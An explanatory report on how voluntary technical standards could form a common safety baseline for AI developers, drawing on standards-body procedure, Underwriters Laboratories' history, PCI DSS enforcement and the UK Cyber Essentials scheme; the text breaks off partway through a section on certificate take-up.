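# Voluntary technical standards as a common safety baseline for AI developers of all sizes

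## What a voluntary standard is and how it becomes a baseline

A voluntary technical standard is a published set of requirements that no law obliges anyone to follow. Such standards cover house wiring, fire doors, data security and, more recently, how companies build and test artificial intelligence. Some become a baseline, the minimum practices expected of everyone in a field, because insurers refuse cover without them, large customers ask for them, or a legislature copies them into law. No single safety baseline yet covers all AI developers, which range from two-person firms to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. Whether a voluntary standard could become that baseline depends on who writes it, what it requires, who checks compliance and who has a reason to insist on it.

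### Standards, laws, policies and pledges

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual formal definition: a standard is a written set of rules or guidelines for repeated use, which its drafters have agreed by consensus and a recognised organisation has approved. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a circular from the White House budget office (OMB) to federal agencies, has a wider definition that includes test methods, vocabularies, labelling rules and management practices, but not professional codes of conduct or institutional codes of ethics.

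A standard, unlike a law, is voluntary. According to course material from the Jean Monnet Program, trade lawyers use the word "standard" only for texts that firms may ignore, and call mandatory ones "technical regulations". A company's own policy is also voluntary, but the company writes it alone and can change it at any time. A public pledge may have many signatories, but it usually states an intention ("we will test our models before release") without enough detail for an outsider to judge whether a signatory has kept it. A standard can supply that detail by specifying the test, the pass mark and the records to keep.

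Some standards set requirements, while others only give guidance. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US telecommunications and information agency, explains that requirements contain the word "shall", while guidelines tend to contain "should" or "may". An auditor can fail a firm for not doing something the standard says it "shall" do. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, uses "should", so a firm that departs from it has not violated a requirement.

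### Who writes standards

The members of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are national standards bodies. A new project needs approval from a simple majority of the members that participate in the relevant committee, and at least five of them must nominate experts. Those experts draft the text in a working group, acting as individuals rather than national delegates. The committee then comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus, which means general agreement, so a minority can be overruled. The text then goes to all members for a three-month vote. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A final two-month vote applies the same thresholds.

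Developing a standard takes about three years, according to an ISO estimate cited by NTIA, and that is a long time in AI. NIST describes a trade-off in timing, because a standard that gets ahead of the science may be useless or harmful, while the technology will have moved on by the time a late one is published.

Government agencies also write voluntary texts. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, in January 2023 after open consultation. A third source is industry consortia, groups of companies with a shared technical interest. Procedures for reviewing drafts vary between organisations. The AI Standards Hub notes that ISO and the British standards body BSI publish drafts for public comment, while some other organisations show them only to members or selected outsiders.

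Procedure matters because a standard can shut a competitor out of a market. OMB reserves the label "voluntary consensus standards body" for organisations with open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and decision by consensus. American antitrust law has a similar test. As Contreras (2019) recounts, a statute shields standards developers from the strictest form of antitrust liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove harm to competition. When the testing firm NSS sued AMTSO, a consortium concerned with testing security software, AMTSO claimed that shield. The Justice Department objected that it was still an open question of fact whether AMTSO's procedures qualified it as a standards developer.

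An older dispute over plastic electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building, shows how a consensus vote can go wrong. The facts come from the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. In 1980 the members of the National Fire Protection Association were due to vote on admitting plastic conduit to the National Electrical Code, the main American wiring standard. Allied Tube, a maker of steel conduit, paid the membership dues and expenses of 155 people so they could attend and vote. The proposal lost by four votes. A jury found that Allied had subverted the consensus process by packing the meeting, and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict, reasoning that Allied had merely lobbied a body similar to a legislature, but the Supreme Court rejected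 that reasoning in 1988.

### What a requirement can look like

A prescriptive requirement specifies exactly what a firm must do. For example, a rule might require an AI developer to encrypt its stored model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to let no one copy them without the approval of two named employees. An inspector can check this in an afternoon, but the rule may become outdated and may not suit every firm.

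An outcome-based requirement specifies a result and leaves the method to the firm, such as "The model shall give usable help on fewer than one in a thousand of the weapons requests in a specified test." This lets firms adopt better methods, but it requires a test that people trust and somebody willing to set the limit.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation plans, records and reviews its work. For example, a clause might require a developer to keep a register of each model's risks, name a person responsible for each risk, and review the register every six months. Because the standard doesn't set a level of performance for products, a firm could meet all of these requirements and still release a dangerous model.

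AI standards have tended to focus on process. NIST counted 28 published projects from the main international committee on AI as of June 2024, and only three focused on measurement. NIST favours performance-based standards in principle, but regards process frameworks as especially important while good metrics are missing. That is a fair defence of them as a stopgap, but NTIA points out that if a standard explains how to measure a risk without setting an acceptable level, nobody can infer from compliance that the risk is acceptable. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that an AI standard should include both performance requirements and a stated level of acceptable risk. Yoo thinks the risk should be compared with what would happen without the AI system, not with zero risk.

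### Who checks, and who pays

Conformity assessment is any procedure for checking whether an organisation or product meets a standard. The cheapest form is self-attestation, in which the organisation states that it complies and no outsider checks. In certification, an outside body confirms in writing that the standard is met. In government inspection, a public official does the checking, and taxes or an industry levy usually cover the cost.

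A firm seeking certification usually pays the certifier, which creates a conflict of interest because a certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient rival. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product-testing organisation that insurers first backed in the 1890s, took some precautions. Its own history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), reports that manufacturers paid whether they passed or failed, that UL declined to act as consulting engineer for products that failed, and that about half of the products submitted around 1916 passed. That pass rate suggests that manufacturers were not buying approval, although the figure comes from UL itself.

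Accreditation adds a second layer of oversight, in which certifiers are themselves approved and supervised. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recognised UL as a testing laboratory for five years from June 1988 and then required it to apply for renewal (OSHA, 1995). A certifier that can lose its approval has a reason to be strict, provided the regulator is prepared to withdraw it.

A checker also has to decide what to examine. William Merrill, UL's founder, told a fire-protection conference in 1914 that testing one sample in a laboratory was not enough, because it showed little about the thousands of items made afterward (speech reprinted in Schulte, 2012, *Fire Protection History-Part 91*). By then, 60 per cent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories, and its inspectors were examining output at about 1,000 factories.

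### How a voluntary text gains force

A voluntary standard often gains force when a gatekeeper, a party that controls access to something firms need, makes compliance a condition of access. The most direct way is by contract. The payment card brands, for example, require shops that take cards to follow a private security standard, through the shops' agreements with banks. Insurers can refuse cover to firms that don't comply, or charge them more. A government can buy only from firms that comply. OMB tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own, in both purchasing and regulation, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

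Customer demand is less binding. A single buyer may have little power, but a supplier that keeps losing sales because it lacks a certificate will eventually get one.

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable firm would have taken, and the claimant can use a well-known standard as evidence of what such a firm does. The standard seldom settles the matter, since a firm may have had good reason to depart from it, and a court may find that a whole industry's practices were too lax. Some American states also offer a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard.

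The last route is adoption into law. The International Code Council's *Why Choose the I Codes* explains that a model building code has no legal standing until a legislature adopts it. After that, it binds like any other law. European law takes a softer approach, called the presumption of conformity, which treats a firm that follows an approved standard as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise.

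### Electrical safety: from insurers to building codes

Several of these routes operated together in the early American electrical industry. The World's Columbian Exposition of 1893 in Chicago had miles of new wiring behind façades of jute and plaster, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover it. They brought in Merrill, then a young electrical inspector in Boston, to inspect the wiring, and Underwriters Laboratories credits his inspections, at least in part, for the insurers' decision to cover the fair. In 1894 Merrill opened a testing laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station, with money from insurers and some equipment makers.

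*125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) describes five incompatible electrical codes in use across the United States by 1896, which made it hard to design a product for the national market. Government inspectors were rare, and most inspectors worked for insurers. In March 1896, 23 people, including representatives of insurers, General Electric, Westinghouse and the telegraph companies, met in New York to agree on a single code. They took the best rules from the existing five and from German and English practice, sent a draft to 1,200 people for comment, and published the first National Electrical Code in 1897. Many states and cities later wrote it into their building codes by reference. Building codes have also adopted UL's own standards. *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023), published by UL's standards-writing arm, ULSE, reports that codes in nearly every state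 require smoke alarms certified to a UL standard.

Merrill recalled that when the laboratory criticised some of the leading automatic sprinklers, their makers visited and began making the improvements. Use of UL's label, which dates from 1906, rose from a few thousand a year to 40 million by 1913. This evidence suggests wide uptake, but it comes from an interested party and doesn't count fires prevented. NIST observes that most standards organisations do not track the effects of their standards at all. A test can also miss a hazard it wasn't designed to find. UL acknowledges that early fire-safety work, including its own, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools.

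### The case for a common baseline, and the problem of size

Economists give three main reasons for a baseline. The first is harm to third parties. A fire in a badly wired building can spread to neighbours who had no say in the wiring, so the owner has too little reason to pay for good work.

Buyers also often cannot see quality. If a sound fire extinguisher and a useless one look alike, customers will not pay extra for the sound one, and its maker must cut corners or lose the sale. UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces the label partly to Merrill's alarm at how easily sellers could market illegitimate fire-protection products. Merrill argued in the 1914 speech that labels kept competition from forcing quality down.

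The remaining reason is that when many parties share a system, the least careful one can undo the work of the rest. Yoo notes that an AI product typically passes through data suppliers, the developer of the underlying model, firms that adapt it and firms that deploy it. A flaw that enters early may reach everyone downstream, and each party may assume that another has checked for it.

But the minutes of the 1896 meeting, which Earley quotes, record a warning that overly strict rules would "stagnate the whole business", as the delegates believed had happened in London. Compliance also burdens small firms more, because much of its cost is fixed. Someone has to read the standard, write the procedures and pay the auditor, whatever the firm's revenue. Suppose that this costs $100,000 a year. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $500,000, and 0.02 per cent for one that takes in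 $500 million. NTIA also found that the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards cited in comments on its AI inquiry would cost over $1,700 to buy, before any updates. Large firms can therefore tolerate, or even welcome, a standard that would drive small rivals out of the market.

OMB asks agencies to consider whether small and medium-sized firms can comply with a standard before the agencies use it. The usual remedy when firms would struggle to comply is tiering, which varies the requirements, or how they are checked, by an organisation's size or risk. But a small firm can still pose a large risk. A faulty switch from a small workshop can burn down the same building as one from General Electric, and relaxing the rules by headcount alone does not reduce that danger.

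## Payment cards: a private security standard enforced by contract

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data, from a village shop to an international bank. No US federal law requires firms to follow it. Card brands such as Visa and Mastercard impose it by contract. Mastercard's security rulebook for merchants, the *SPME Manual*, describes PCI DSS and its companion standards as a "minimum baseline". The standard covers millions of small firms, and several groups have measured compliance, with conflicting results.

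### From card brand to shop

When thieves steal card numbers and run up charges, US law stops the bank that issued the card from passing the loss on to its customer. MacCarthy points out in *Government and Private Sector Roles in Providing Information Security* that a payment processor whose weak security allowed the theft bears none of that loss, and that merchants also feel less pressure than banks to invest in security.

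Visa and Mastercard each began a security programme in the early 2000s, and the industry merged their rules into a single standard in 2004. In 2006, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese brand JCB formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which took over the standard. The council writes the standard and approves the companies that assess and scan merchants, but it leaves enforcement to the card brands.

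The card brands enforce the standard through banks. A shop that takes cards has an account with an acquiring bank, which collects its card payments through the network. The network's contract makes the bank responsible for the shop's compliance, and the bank passes that duty on in its own contract with the shop. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* says that Visa may charge the bank if a shop fails to comply. The bank must pay, and may not present the charge as one that Visa imposed on the shop. MacCarthy lists the possible penalties as fines and, in extreme cases, a ban on processing transactions. The threat of a ban makes the card networks strong gatekeepers, since few shops can afford to turn cards away.

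### The twelve requirements

The standard has twelve main requirements. Firms must install network controls such as firewalls, configure their systems securely, protect stored account data, encrypt card data that crosses public networks, guard against malicious software, and keep their own software secure. They must also give access only to staff who need it, identify every user, control physical access, log activity, test their security regularly, and maintain security policies.

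Many of the detailed rules are prescriptive. For example, a merchant may not store a card's security code after the transaction, because the code has no further legitimate use and would help a thief make counterfeit cards. Version 3.2.1, which took effect in 2019, came with 417 test procedures for assessors.

Version 4.0 appeared in March 2022, with stricter rules but more freedom in how firms meet them. Version 4.0.1 only corrected and clarified it. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024), version 4.0.1 became the only supported version after 31 December 2024, and the newest requirements took effect on 31 March 2025. It was still current in July 2026, when *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) announced a guide mapping it to NIST's general security framework.

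### The same rules, with different proof

In Visa's *Compliance Validation*, the duty to comply is "separate and distinct" from the duty to prove it. The technical requirements are broadly the same for every merchant, but the proof depends on how many card transactions it handles. Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* gives these figures for 30 June 2015:

| Level | Visa transactions a year | US merchants | Share of Visa transactions | Merchants with validated compliance |
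|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | 476 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 to 6 million | 1,088 | 13% | 93% |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million, online only | 3,586 | Under 5% | 67% |
| 4 | Under 1 million | About 5 million | 32% | "Moderate" |

The top two levels contained only 1,564 merchants but handled 63 per cent of transactions, so checking them closely covered most of the card traffic at modest cost. The difficulty is at Level 4, where almost a third of transactions ran through about five million businesses. Visa gave no compliance percentage for this level, but described compliance as moderate among merchants with stand-alone card terminals and lower among those whose payment software was part of a larger system.

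Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* sets out the proof required at each level. A Level 1 merchant needs a full assessment every year, ending in a Report on Compliance. This can be signed by an approved outside assessor, a certified member of the merchant's own staff or, unless the law forbids it, one of its executives, so even the top level does not always involve an outside audit. Level 2 merchants fill in an annual self-assessment questionnaire, with help from a qualified assessor for some versions of the form. Level 3 and 4 merchants also use a questionnaire, but Mastercard does not require them to validate their compliance. Instead, their banks must show that they have a programme for managing the risk.

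Mastercard told Level 2 merchants to pay for an outside assessment by the end of 2010, then postponed the deadline to June 2011 and made the assessment optional, according to American Banker's *MasterCard Revises Level 2 Merchant PCI Measure*.

Both brands now reduce the burden on merchants that adopt safer technology. Visa waives the annual proof of compliance if at least 75 per cent of a merchant's transactions go through chip terminals, approved encryption, or a system that replaces card numbers with substitutes. Mastercard's *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025) excuses qualifying merchants from both complying and proving that they comply. In a bulletin on small merchants, Visa (2015) told acquiring banks that it would collect more information on their use of chip terminals and encryption. Such technology may help a small shop more than a questionnaire does, because if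 the shop never holds usable card numbers, thieves have little to take and the owner doesn't need to become a security expert.

### Why the compliance figures disagree

Compliance among large American merchants rose quickly in the standard's early years. MacCarthy cites a rise from 36 per cent at the end of 2006 to 90 per cent by 2009, and by then almost all large merchants had also stopped storing security codes. Visa's 2015 table shows 95 per cent compliance among Level 1 merchants, which suggests that the gains lasted.

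Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, from the telecoms company's security consultancy, gives much lower compliance figures. It puts full compliance at 48.4 per cent in 2015, the year of Visa's count. The figure was 43.4 per cent in 2020, 32.4 per cent in 2022 and 14.3 per cent in 2023.

Much of the difference comes from when compliance was checked. Visa counted merchants that had validated their compliance, and a firm can fix problems just before its annual assessment. Verizon used draft reports from interim checks, several months before the final assessment, to see whether controls had stayed in place. Nearly all the firms in its data had passed an earlier assessment. The same company can therefore count as compliant in Visa's table and noncompliant in Verizon's data.

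Verizon's measure is also all-or-nothing, so a firm fails if it lacks a single control. On average, the firms Verizon studied in 2023 lacked only 4.5 per cent of the required controls. If a firm had to keep 250 controls in place, and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of working on a given day, the firm would be fully compliant on only about 8 per cent of days.

The sample also seems to be small. The 2023 percentages for the twelve requirements all match whole numbers of firms out of 63, and the 2022 figures fit a total of 34. The fall from 32.4 to 14.3 per cent was therefore probably from 11 firms out of 34 to 9 out of 63. Verizon attributes part of the fall to the work of moving to version 4, and says it doesn't know what share of the world's assessments its data cover. Interim scores were also low in earlier Verizon reports cited by Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, in which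 92.5, 88.9 and then 80 per cent of firms failed.

The 2023 figures appear to be the most recent in the series, so they don't cover the period since version 4 became compulsory. They also leave out most small merchants, because Verizon's data come from full assessor reports rather than questionnaires.

### A deliberately flawed shop

Most small online merchants rely on the questionnaire and a remote scan, in which a security company probes the merchant's website and issues a certificate if it passes. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how strict these scans were. They built an online shop from real e-commerce software and planted 35 security faults in it. Twenty-nine were detectable from outside, and the council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before receiving a certificate.

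The researchers then used six scanning services, four with the council's approval and two without. The approved services charged between $250 and $2,995 a year. After each service's first scan, the researchers fixed only the faults the service told them to fix, then ordered another scan. They repeated this until the shop passed, then counted the faults that remained.

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious faults. The best approved scanner detected 21 of the 29 detectable faults, and the version of the shop it certified still had 7. The other approved services left 15 or 18, and the unapproved ones left 20 and 25. Two of the approved services used the same scanning system, so the experiment compared five scanning systems.

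Some of this was due to the limits of the technology. The planted faults included two login forms open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a text field. No payment scanner found either weakness, although each service whose traffic the researchers counted sent the shop tens of thousands of probing requests. Of four general website scanners, one found one of the weaknesses and the other three found neither.

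The services found other faults but let them pass. All six noticed that outsiders could reach the shop's database from the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, yet only two required a repair. Rahaman and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, the usual conflict of interest when clients pay their own certifier.

To see whether real shops had similar problems, the researchers ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 websites that took card payments in May 2019. They found at least one fault on 94 per cent of the sites, and 86 per cent had a fault for which they should have lost their certificate.

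The 86 per cent figure depends heavily on a single fault. On 63 per cent of sites, the researchers found no integrity check on scripts loaded from other companies. Such a check lets a customer's browser reject a script that an attacker has altered. Criminals use altered scripts to copy card details as customers type them. Verizon's report describes a 2018 attack of this kind on an airline, which affected 380,000 transactions. Even if the missing check were not counted as a fault, at least 43 per cent of the sites would have failed, because that many had two or more disqualifying faults.

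The researchers did not see the shops' certificates but assumed that most shops had passed a scan, because acquiring banks require one. If some shops had never submitted a passing report, the bank was at fault rather than the scanner.

The council passed the findings to the companies that run its tests for scanners. It told the researchers that it keeps changing those tests to stop scanners from gaming them, and that it warns or removes scanners after customers complain. Version 4 has since added rules requiring merchants to list and authorise the scripts on their payment pages.

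A merchant's answers to the questionnaire are harder to check than its website. Rahaman and colleagues found that 271 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version concerned company policies or features that no outside scanner could verify. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69. The researchers also found no direct legal penalty for false answers, although a card brand might fine the merchant if a breach later exposed the problem.

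### Breaches at firms that had passed

Two large breaches damaged confidence in the assessments. Heartland, a payment processor, was on Visa's public list of compliant companies until Visa removed it after a breach. In a March 2009 speech, Visa's Ellen Richey blamed Heartland's lack of "ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance". In 2013 the retailer Target, which was also officially compliant, lost the details of 40 million cards through weak practices on its internal network.

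Visa's general reply, in the same 2009 speech quoted by MacCarthy, was that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of its breach. A firm can pass an assessment without being compliant, but MacCarthy doesn't see this as evidence of a weakness in the standard. An assessor often tests a sample of systems and may miss a fault, and a firm that was compliant in January may not be in June.

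That explanation is reasonable, but the claim is weak evidence that the standard works. If the standard gave no protection, and 80 per cent of all firms had some control out of place at any time, as in one of Verizon's earlier samples, then 80 per cent of breached firms would still be non-compliant. Investigators also examine a breached firm far more thoroughly than an ordinary assessor would, and they already know where the thieves got in, so they are likely to find a failure somewhere among the hundreds of controls.

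A fair test would compare breached firms with similar firms that had not been breached, using investigators who did not know which firms were which. If the standard works, the breached firms should have had more controls missing. Visa's rules allow for the possibility that a compliant firm is breached: Visa may waive its charges if a forensic investigation finds no sign of non-compliance before or during the breach. A public count of those waivers, with the investigators' reasons, would also let outsiders judge the claim. Without such data, they have to trust companies with money at stake, since a finding of non-compliance can justify a charge.

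If Heartland and Target were non-compliant despite having passed their assessments, as the reply implies, then banks and customers could learn little from a pass about whether a company was secure.

### Are the banks too lenient?

Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, blame the acquiring banks. A bank earns money from the merchants it supervises and may lose a merchant's account if it punishes that merchant severely. They recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of which firms comply, rather than larger fines, which might lead some merchants to stop taking cards.

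The conflict of interest is real, and the scanner study gives the argument some support. Rahaman and colleagues judged the banks' checking to be weak, partly because nobody can efficiently read millions of reports and questionnaires by hand. Web browsers, which don't depend on fees from the certificate issuers they police, have been stricter gatekeepers. However, Visa's charges fall on the bank, which gives it some reason to be strict. Park and Hastings also do not document a bank that overlooked a violation to keep a client. Their evidence is an unsound comparison with three public laws.

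They give PCI DSS a "success rate" of 32 per cent, from Verizon's strict interim measure, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a rate of 92 per cent. The HIPAA figure doesn't come from any measurement of compliance. Park and Hastings derived it from the number of penalties, using this formula:

success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties ÷ organisations)

In 2022 there were 22 HIPAA penalties among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations, which gives a success rate of 91 to 93 per cent. The multiplier of 10,000 is arbitrary. With a multiplier of 1,000, HIPAA would score over 99 per cent, and with 100,000 it would score 12 to 27 per cent, below PCI DSS. The same method gave 87 per cent for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, based on 493 penalties among 36.7 million organisations. With a multiplier of 100,000, the GDPR's success rate would be minus 34 per cent.

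A worse problem than the choice of multiplier is that, under this formula, fewer penalties always mean a higher score. Firms would score as perfectly compliant if the regulator never punished anyone, so the scores cannot show that tougher enforcement makes firms comply.

The 70 per cent figure for NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, is the projected share of member states, 19 out of 27, that would pass the necessary national laws by the end of 2025. Only eight had done so by May of that year. The figure tracks legislation and does not measure whether any company had secured its systems.

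The paper includes some direct evidence on the GDPR from surveys, which found that 30 per cent of organisations in 2018 and 42 per cent in 2019 could answer people's requests for their personal data within the legal time limit. Those results are close to the PCI DSS figure that Park and Hastings treat as a sign of failure.

Industry sources put PCI DSS penalties at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. Park and Hastings calculate that the maximum is less than a thousandth of one per cent of Meta's revenue, but this comparison is also misleading for small firms. Even $5,000 a month would take 12 per cent of the revenue of a shop that brings in $500,000 a year.

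### Public law and private control

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, helped the card brands enforce the standard. From 2005 it brought cases against companies, arguing that poor data security was an unfair business practice. MacCarthy shows that its allegations closely matched the standard's requirements. The FTC alleged, for instance, that the retailer BJ's Wholesale had kept card information for up to thirty days without a business need. Lawyers began to warn clients that ignoring PCI DSS could lead to a federal case. MacCarthy credits the FTC with part of the rise in compliance between 2006 and 2010, so it is hard to say how much the contracts achieved by themselves.

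Some states have written parts of the standard into law. Rahaman and colleagues name Nevada, Minnesota and Washington. These laws are narrower than the general security safe harbours some states offer, because they concern card data. MacCarthy criticises Minnesota's law for prescribing very specific measures, and argues that such laws can discourage better or cheaper methods. A statute that copies a technical rule may keep it in force long after the council has changed it. If the statute instead refers to the council's latest text, the council, a private body, can change what the law requires.

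This strengthens an objection from retailers, who complain that the card brands control a standard that merchants have to pay for. The brands founded the council, and they decide how much proof to demand and when to impose charges. The council did consult its board of advisors, a group of assessors and its main participating organisations before issuing version 4.0.1. But the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1*, which opened work on the next version in June 2026, invited comments only from "eligible" stakeholders, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to download the document. A shop owner outside that group must follow the resulting rules without a say in them, which falls short of the open participation that OMB expects of a voluntary consensus standards body.

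## Cyber Essentials and the connected-device code: two British baselines

The British government began with voluntary schemes when it set out to spread basic computer security. It had no hold over most firms comparable to that of card networks, which can cut off a shop that ignores their rules. Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme launched in June 2014, is open to organisations of any size and remains optional outside certain contracts. A 2018 code of practice for makers of internet-connected devices was also voluntary, but it became a European standard and then, in part, British law. A 2025 code on the security of AI systems has so far followed the same course as the device code.

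### Five controls

Cyber Essentials grew out of an investigation into break-ins at several large organisations. The investigators worked for CESG, the forerunner of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which now owns the scheme. Anne W writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the investigators judged that the attackers were capable but had used ordinary techniques, and that one or more of five controls would have stopped them.

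A Cyber Essentials applicant must put a firewall between its network and the internet and set up its computers securely, for instance by switching off services it doesn't need. It must also limit each user's access to what the job requires, guard against malicious software, and install updates that fix known weaknesses.

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, a 2025 brochure, explains why the scheme has only five controls. The designers assumed an attacker on the internet who used publicly known tools. Outside experts suggested many more controls, but each one would make the scheme harder and more expensive for applicants, so the designers asked whether it would make a real difference against that attacker. The scheme therefore doesn't address advanced attacks aimed at a particular organisation. The government's web page *Cyber Essentials scheme* overstates the scheme's reach by promising help against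 "almost all cyber threats".

Most of the controls are prescriptive. That suits a small firm with no security staff, but a large organisation with old equipment may have good reasons to do things differently. The NCSC now offers such organisations a separate route, called Pathways, if they can show that other measures give the same protection against common attacks. This gives large organisations more flexibility, whereas tiering usually eases the rules for small firms.

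### Two grades of certificate

The basic certificate and the higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, cover the same five controls. For the basic certificate, a firm fills in an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor marks the answers. The assessor doesn't test the firm's computers, so the basic certificate is only somewhat stronger than self-attestation. For Plus, an assessor tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

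IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, lists the basic fee in *The Benefits of Certification* as £320 for organisations with fewer than 10 employees, £440 for 10 to 49, £500 for 50 to 249 and £600 for larger ones, plus tax. The NCSC states on its *Cyber Essentials* web page that the price of Plus depends on the size and complexity of the network. In November 2026 the government cut the basic fee by 75 per cent for small and medium-sized firms, which now pay between £80 and £125, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026).

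Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) describes two other reasons to certify. A British organisation with a turnover under £20 million that certifies its whole operation can get free cyber insurance, with £25,000 of cover and a 24-hour helpline. Suppliers also need a certificate for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services.

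IASME licenses over 400 companies to assess applicants. Those companies can also sell applicants advice on how to pass, a service that Underwriters Laboratories refused to offer makers of failed products. Only 1.1 per cent of applicants for the basic certificate fail, partly because anyone can read the questions for free and fix problems before applying. But because nearly everyone passes, the questionnaire can't do much to distinguish secure firms from those that overrate their own security. That leaves the scheme open to adverse selection, in which poor performers join for the reputation because joining is cheap and nobody checks closely.

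### The 2024 evaluation

In July 2023 the science and technology ministry, DSIT, hired Pye Tait to assess the scheme's effects. The firm ran two surveys that autumn. One drew 606 responses from organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and the other drew 516 from organisations that had never had one. Pye Tait also interviewed 33 of the scheme's users.

Eighty-two per cent of Cyber Essentials users were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, 85 per cent said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks, and 76 per cent had taken further security measures. Users were also more worried about being attacked, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations without certification. Pye Tait attributes this to greater awareness, though the reason may be that organisations with more to lose are more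 likely to certify.

None of these figures shows whether users suffered fewer successful attacks. Pye Tait decided against counting attacks because they may be rare and organisations may conceal them. It also considered surveying firms before and after certification, which would have been a better test, but compared users with non-users instead because that was quicker.

That comparison has weaknesses, most of which Pye Tait acknowledges. IASME and the certifying companies passed the survey link to their own clients, so nobody knows how many received it, and satisfied clients may have been more likely to answer. Only 6 per cent of the uncertified organisations that interviewers telephoned took part. Pye Tait weighted the uncertified group to resemble the users in size and location, but did not match the two groups on anything else, including how careful they had been before the users were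 certified.

The uncertified organisations reported similarly high understanding and confidence. Pye Tait attributes this to overconfidence. That may be right, but the users may also be overconfident, and the evaluation counts their confidence among the scheme's benefits.

Pye Tait also asked users how far they would have adopted each control if they had never certified. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. At face value, these scores mean certification changed very little. Pye Tait suggests that users may have overestimated their own diligence, or may have cared about security already. But some interviews point to real changes. One large company had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life and said nobody would have been tracking them without the scheme.

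The evidence for the controls themselves is better. Pye Tait cites two studies by Such and colleagues. In the first, from 2015, the five controls dealt with 99 per cent of a set of 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The second, from 2019, covered 137 weaknesses found at 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully dealt with 69 per cent of these and partly dealt with another 29 per cent. These results support the NCSC's choice of controls, but the controls only protect firms that have put them in place, and the basic certificate doesn't test whether they have.

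### Do certified firms make 92 per cent fewer claims?

Officials most often cite an insurance figure. In the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Clark, said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make a claim, and offered this as proof that the scheme improves security.

Anne W attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* names the insurer as American International Group. The official statements of the figure omit the numbers of policies and claims, the period, and the size and industry of the firms in each group. An earlier version, based on claims in 2022, put the reduction at 80 per cent and compared certified and uncertified organisations that held the same policy.

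But firms choose whether to certify. Suppose, using invented figures, that only careful firms do. A thousand careful firms make 10 claims a year because they were already installing updates and limiting access before they applied. A thousand other firms make 50. The certified firms make 80 per cent fewer claims, even though the scheme has had no effect.

If the other firms claimed at 12.5 per cent instead, the gap would be 92 per cent, again with no effect from the scheme. But the gap would also be 92 per cent if the other firms claimed at 5 per cent and certification cut the careful firms' rate from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The scheme would then have prevented 60 per cent of the careful firms' claims, a very good result for a few hundred pounds. The published figure is consistent with both cases.

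The users' statements that they would have adopted the controls anyway suggest that selection explains at least part of the gap. The insurance itself may add to it, because firms that get a policy free may be less likely to remember it or bother to claim than firms that paid for one. Free cover is available only up to £20 million of turnover, so the figure may be a poor guide to larger firms. The NCSC's brochure also credits the reduction to firms with the controls "in place", but the figure compares firms with and without a certificate.

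Even so, a difference in carefulness would have to be very large to produce a 12.5-fold gap by itself, and the studies of the controls make some real effect likely, though its size is unknown. The government could measure it fairly cheaply, because its 2026 package includes free certification for some small suppliers. If more suppliers apply than there are places, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare the breaches and claims of the two groups.

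### Take-up

In the year to March 2025, the Cyber Essentials scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates. Firms with fewer than 10 employees received 35 per cent of the basic certificates, firms with 10 to 49 employees another 35 per cent, medium-sized firms 20 per cent and large firms 10 per cent.

The totals for the year to June 2026 were 46,245 and 15,185. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), from a security company, compares the government's counts with the number of British businesses that have employees:

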